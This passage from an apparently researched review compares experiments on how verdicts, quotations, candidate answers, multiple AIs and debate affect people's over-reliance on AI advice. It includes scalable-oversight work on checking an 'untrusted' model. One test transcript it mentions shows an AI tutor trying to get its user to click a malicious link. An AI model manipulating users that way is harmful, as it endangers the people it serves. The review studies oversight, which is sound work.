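| Search results and quotations | 73.3%, higher | 79.3%, higher | 64.0%, no clear change |
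| Quotations, reasoning and verdict | 69.8%, no clear change | 86%, higher | about 45%, lower |
| The same, with confidence | no clear change | 84%, higher | lower |
| Verdict and confidence | no clear change | higher | lower |
| Verdict alone | no clear change | higher | no clear change |
| Reasoning or confidence without a verdict (two groups) | no clear change | higher | no clear change |
| Opposing arguments for both answers | 64.9%, no clear change | no clear change | no clear change |

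(The 45% follows from the other two figures in its row. One caption in the paper puts the unassisted group at 69.3%, but 67.3% fits the split between right and wrong verdicts.)

Quotations were the only form of help that clearly raised accuracy overall. They helped when the AI was right and did not detectably reduce accuracy when it was wrong. Adding the reasoning and the verdict made raters much more accurate when the AI was right, but lowered their accuracy by about 16 percentage points when it was wrong.

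The evidence for quotations is weaker than it looks in the table. Even if no form of help worked, there was roughly a one in five chance that at least one of the nine assisted groups would differ from the unassisted group as clearly as the quotations group did (p = 0.023). Raters with quotations were significantly more accurate than those who saw a verdict with confidence and those who saw opposing arguments, but not than those in any other assisted group, including the one that saw only a verdict.

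### Whether the verdict does the harm

When the AI was wrong, showing raters its verdict and confidence cut their odds of answering correctly by 30%. Showing them the verdict with quotations and reasoning cut those odds by 54%, or by 47% if they also saw the confidence. The verdict alone had no significant effect, which counts against the idea that the verdict itself causes over-reliance.

But the bare verdict may still have done harm. The bare verdict and two forms of help without a verdict each lowered the odds by between 16% and 29%, though none of these drops was statistically significant. The largest was close to the 30% drop that was significant. The experiment is too small to show that a bare verdict is safer than a verdict with a percentage beside it.

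When the AI was wrong, accuracy also fell slightly in the two groups without a verdict. Reasoning can reveal the AI's conclusion even without a label. If the AI has argued that several sources confirm each claim in a sentence, a rater can infer that it considers the sentence accurate. The effect seems to depend on whether the information shown points raters towards an answer, with or without a label.

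Even the quotations were not neutral, because the AI chose them and they came from an output that had reached the same verdict the other groups saw. They could still be useful when that verdict was wrong, since an accurate quotation can accompany a wrong conclusion. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that this limits their test for over-reliance, which sorts sentences by the final verdict without considering whether the evidence was sound. So the 64.0% does not show that raters can resist misleading evidence, because some of the evidence may not have been misleading.

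Whether quotations are the better aid also depends on how often the AI is right. Suppose raters kept responding to right and wrong outputs as these groups did, whatever the AI's accuracy:

| | AI right on 60% | AI right on 75% | AI right on 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unassisted | 67% | 69% | 70% |
| Search results and quotations | 73% | 75% | 78% |
| Quotations, reasoning and verdict | 70% | 76% | 82% |
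| Always following the AI | 60% | 75% | 90% |

Raters do best with quotations alone when the AI's accuracy is below about 75%, and by taking its verdict every time when its accuracy is higher. The full output is the best choice at almost no level of accuracy. The calculation is crude, since people who saw that an AI was nearly always right would probably follow it more. It does fit the paper's observation that some of the fuller forms of help did better than quotations on sentences where the AI was more confident.

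Quotations also take time to read. All nine forms of help slowed raters down, and raters who saw quotations took much longer per sentence than unassisted raters. Extra time alone can't explain why quotations helped, because raters who saw only search results were the slowest and hardly improved.

### A bonus, and more practice

Jain and colleagues offered new groups a bonus worth an hour's pay for completing at least six ratings with 80% accuracy, to see whether raters would resist wrong verdicts if accuracy paid. Raters with quotations were right on 72.4% of the low-confidence sentences and unassisted raters on 68.9%, a difference that was no longer significant.

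The bonus did not reduce over-reliance among raters who saw quotations, reasoning and the verdict. When the AI was wrong, their odds of being right were a little under half the unassisted group's without the bonus, and about a third with it. The gap widened partly because the unassisted group did better on those sentences with the bonus.

In Vasconcelos and colleagues' maze study, by contrast, a larger bonus made people follow fewer wrong suggestions. This may be because all of a maze's walls are on the screen, so anyone who makes the effort can find the mistake, while a rater who doubts a claim about algae may search for a long time and find nothing decisive. The bonus schemes also differed. Each correct maze earned money, but a rater who expected to fall short of 80% had nothing to gain from one more right answer.

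The advantage of quotations did not last either, though at first it seemed to grow. In a follow-up, 264 people rated the 280 sentences with search results and quotations, and their majority answer was right on 84.5% of them. Combined with the AI's verdicts on the other sentences, overall accuracy was 91.3%, compared with 89.3% when people rated without assistance. But the unassisted ratings came from the first round, and many of the 264 had practised since then.

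A last round removed most of this problem by running assisted and unassisted groups at the same time, with raters from the same pool, who by then had more experience. Unassisted raters were right on 74.1% of the 280 sentences, up from 67.3%. Combined accuracy was 90.5% with quotations and 90.3% without, no longer a detectable difference, so most of the earlier two-point gain probably came from practice.

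In the same round, showing raters the AI's full output with its confidence lowered their accuracy from 74.1% to 70.0%. By then the raters were about 14 percentage points more accurate than the AI on these sentences, so moving towards its verdict did more harm. They may also have learned to find good pages themselves, which would explain why the AI's quotations had stopped helping. A display that helps beginners slightly can therefore harm experienced raters, and a designer who tests it only on beginners would miss this.

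### Two candidate answers

An AI can also weaken its verdict by offering two possible answers. Xu and colleagues showed 46 people the AI's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation, on the questions where its confidence was lowest. On the 122 test questions, individual accuracy rose from 28.4% without help to 38.3%, just above the AI's 37.7%. When people's answers were combined by majority vote, the number correct rose only from 43 to 47, compared with 46 for the AI.

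| | Without help | With two candidates |
|---|---|---|
| AI's main answer right (46 questions) | 43.5% | 60.9% |
| AI's main answer wrong (76 questions) | 19.3% | 24.6% |

Of the gains in the first two rows, only the first is significant. Xu and colleagues take this as evidence of over-reliance. They add that people adopted the AI's suggestion in 77% of cases when it was right and in 61% when it was wrong.

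By Jain and colleagues' test, this isn't over-reliance, since people with help did no worse than people without it on the questions the AI got wrong. If anything, they did slightly better, because the second candidate was sometimes correct. The two gains also may not really differ, because a 12-point gap between them could easily be chance given the published margins of error.

The suggestions could mislead people on individual questions. On 15 questions, neither candidate answer was right, and the assisted majority got the question wrong while the unassisted majority got it right. Some of these questions were matters of taste, such as choosing the funniest cartoon caption, and others were tedious logic puzzles on which people could avoid the work by accepting a suggestion. On 20 other questions, one candidate answer was right, but the assisted majority still got the question wrong. In some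 of these, the right answer was listed second, and people seem to have focused on the first.

That habit matters when someone is torn between two answers. If the AI shows the same two as its candidates, the display gives her no reason to choose one over the other except their order, so she may treat the first as the verdict.

The same paper tested a method in which the AI broke each question into smaller ones, answered those it was confident about, left the rest to the participant, and then assembled a final answer. Accuracy on the low-confidence questions was 26.3%, slightly below the unassisted 28.4%. The method helped with chains of facts that people could look up one at a time, but it failed on every transcript where people had to decide whether an AI assistant was behaving suspiciously. In one, an AI tutor tried to get its user to click on a malicious link, but the advising AI produced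 ten smaller questions about gardening, the topic of the lesson, and none about the tutor's behaviour.

### Several AIs that agree or differ

In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) gave 260 people in Japan advice from one, three or five AIs. Each participant judged 50 cases of one of three kinds: whether someone earned over $50,000, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether a speed-dater would want to see their partner again. They first answered without advice, and were right 64% of the time on average. Then they read each AI's prediction with an explanation and answered again. The AIs were small statistical models, each right on exactly 35 of the 50 cases.

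With three AIs instead of one, accuracy rose from 70.6% to 73.7% on income and from 64% to 68% on dating, with no significant change on reoffending. Five AIs brought no further gain. How often people switched depended much less on the number of AIs than on whether they agreed:

| Switch rate, to the majority's answer | Income | Reoffending | Dating |
|---|---|---|---|
| One AI | 54% | 33% | 43% |
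| Three AIs, all agree | 84% | 56% | 63% |
| Three AIs, two against one | 44% | 28% | 35% |
| Five AIs, all agree | 88% | 67% | 65% |
| Five AIs, four against one | 74% | 38% | 42% |
| Five AIs, three against two | 30% | 21% | 28% |

Tsuchiya and Baba attribute the high rates under agreement partly to conformity, and some participants did say that a majority made them feel they had to follow. But agreement is also evidence that an answer is right. If three AIs are each right 70% of the time and make unrelated mistakes, they are right 93% of the time when all three agree. Under the same assumptions, a majority of two to one or three to two is right 70% of the time, the same as a single AI. People followed these narrow majorities less than they followed one AI, so if the mistakes had been unrelated, they would have been giving the dissenters too much weight.

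However, the AIs' mistakes were related. All the models had learned from the same 500 cases. On the income task, people who had disagreed with a unanimous panel of three switched to its answer 84% of the time and ended up right 57% of the time. The panel was therefore right in at most 73% of those disagreements, even if every answer people kept was wrong. If the models' mistakes had been unrelated, it should have been right in about 88%. Agreement among three AIs trained on the same cases is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent ones, and participants saw nothing on the screen about this.

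Agreement among the three AIs also made people follow advice more, whether it was right or wrong, and did little to help them tell the difference. On the income task, participants adopted 90% of right advice and resisted 21% of wrong advice when the AIs agreed, compared with 46% and 60% when the AIs split. These shares add up to 111% when the AIs agreed and 106% when they split, where 100% means participants could not tell right advice from wrong. For the other two tasks, the sums lie between 91% and 106%.

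Another 88 people saw the three AIs with photographs, names and a chatty style. Their switch rates were not detectably different.

### Hearing both sides

Debate presents the best case for each answer, so it deliberately gives people the conflicting verdicts that a split panel gives them by accident. In Jain and colleagues' version, raters read two complete outputs, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and one that it was inaccurate. They were not told which side the AI favoured, so unsurprisingly they did not over-rely on its verdict. But the debate did not help them either, and they may have ignored the arguments. The debate display had twice as much text as the next longest one, and Jain and colleagues had not trained their model to argue for both sides.

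In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested arguments for both sides on people who were much closer to guessing. They studied how people can check the answers of an "untrusted" model, which may know more than the people checking it but can't simply be taken at its word. The 192 participants each answered four questions with two possible answers, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. On their own, participants were right 55% of the time. When they said they were doing more than guessing, they were right 60% of the time. If their guesses were right half the time, about half of all their answers were guesses.

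Participants then talked to GPT-3.5, now a very old model. They knew it was usually but not always right, and the researchers had chosen the four questions so that its initial answer was right on three of them. Half of the participants first read the model's arguments for both answers.

After the conversation, people were right 71% of the time, a large improvement, but they would have been right 75% of the time if they had always accepted the model's initial answer. Those who had read both arguments were right 73% of the time and the others 69%, a difference too small to show that the arguments improved accuracy overall. The arguments made people move less towards the model's answer, and people who had read them were more accurate when that answer was wrong. Recchia and colleagues had not planned this last comparison, so another study would need to confirm it.

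Questioning the model sometimes led people to the right answer. In the 192 cases where the model's initial answer was wrong, people ended up with the right one in 72. In 20 of these, the model changed its answer during the conversation and supported the right one throughout. In another 40, people noticed it contradicting itself or worked out the answer from its responses. Those 40 cases make up only about one in five of the model's wrong initial answers, and people spent roughly seven minutes on each question.

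In the same paper, Recchia and colleagues reanalysed data from Bowman and colleagues, who had reported in 2022 that people who chatted with a language model did better on hard questions than either the people or the model alone. On factual questions, people who went beyond a single exchange were *less* likely to be right, which is a reason to doubt that longer questioning is always worth it. Harder questions probably led to longer conversations, which could explain some of the pattern. Recchia and colleagues suggest that much of the success came from people answering when they knew the answer and otherwise deferring to the model. This approach is close to tie-breaking, and it seems to have served people well in that study.

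Looking for evidence after seeing the answer can also reinforce a mistake. In a second study, Recchia and colleagues let people research a model's answers online, and the participants became more confident in those answers, even the wrong ones. Evidence may therefore not protect people from a verdict they have already read. Jain and colleagues' raters with quotations saw no verdict while they read, which may partly explain why the quotations did no harm.

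### Answering first, and reading explanations

If a verdict affects how people interpret the evidence, they could form their own opinion before seeing the verdict. The best-known test of this idea is *To Trust or to Think* (2021) by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos. Jain and colleagues cite it for the finding that making people decide before they see the advice can reduce over-reliance. But in the rearrest experiment that Guo and colleagues reanalysed, answering first did not help people choose when to change their answer.

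Answering before seeing the AI's advice does not guarantee that people will keep a right answer. All of Tsuchiya and Baba's participants answered first, and on the income task they still gave up most of their right answers when three AIs agreed on a wrong one. Recchia and colleagues' participants also answered before their conversations with the model. Since nobody in either experiment saw the advice from the start, neither experiment can show how much worse people would have done without answering first.

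Someone who is torn and has to answer before seeing advice must name an answer she does not believe in. She may then discount advice against it, as people with their own estimates did in Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel's experiment. A rater who typed "unsupported" as a guess might begin to defend it. Asking her how likely each label is would record her doubt without making her choose one.

Explanations are the most common addition to a verdict, and their effects look contradictory. In the very hard mazes, a path drawn on the screen reduced over-reliance. In Jain and colleagues' fact-checking task, the groups that saw a verdict with reasoning over-relied the most.

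The two results fit together if an explanation helps only when it is easier to check than the question is to answer. A path that runs through a wall is visibly wrong. A paragraph about what several sources confirm is no easier to check than the sentence itself unless the rater opens the sources, but it still makes the verdict more convincing. Similarly, Xu and colleagues noticed in their single questions that suggestions worked well when they pointed people to one passage in a long story, because confirming a hunch took less effort than rereading the whole story.

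Quotations fall in between. A rater can read one in seconds and see whether it supports the claim, but can't see what the AI left out. According to Jain and colleagues, a 2023 fact-checking study by Si and colleagues also found that showing people retrieved passages prevented over-reliance. Explanations arguing both sides reduced over-reliance too, but made people ignore more of the good advice.

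### Hard cases and unsure people

These experiments were mostly about hard cases, but a case can be hard for the AI, or for people on average, while a particular person feels sure about it.

| Design | How researchers chose the cases | Confidence before the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues' ten screens | AI's confidence was low | Not recorded |
| Xu and colleagues' two candidates | AI's confidence was low | Not recorded |
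| Tsuchiya and Baba's panels | People were right about 64% of the time | Recorded, but switch rates not broken down by it |
| Recchia and colleagues' arguments | Most people lacked the knowledge | Recorded, but accuracy after the conversation not broken down by it |

Recchia and colleagues' experiment comes closest to testing unsure people, since its participants did little better than chance on their own. But it compared arguments for both sides with open conversation, and no group saw evidence without an answer. The result favouring quotations comes from raters who were right two-thirds of the time unaided, and many of them may have felt quite sure.

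Whether quotations would help a torn rater depends on what she is missing. The rater judging the algae sentence still lacks a page that calls phosphorus a fertilizer. If the AI quotes one, she is no longer in doubt and knows why the sentence is accurate. If its quotations only call phosphorus a nutrient, she is as torn as before, and a verdict could still help her choose.

A screen could therefore show the quotations first and offer the verdict only to raters who report that they still can't decide. None of these experiments tried that order. On the low-confidence sentences, the AI was right in an estimated 59% of the cases that left raters torn, so its verdict would add about nine right answers per hundred such cases compared with guessing. The gain would probably be smaller, because the AI is likely to do worse on sentences that raters still can't decide after a second round of reading.
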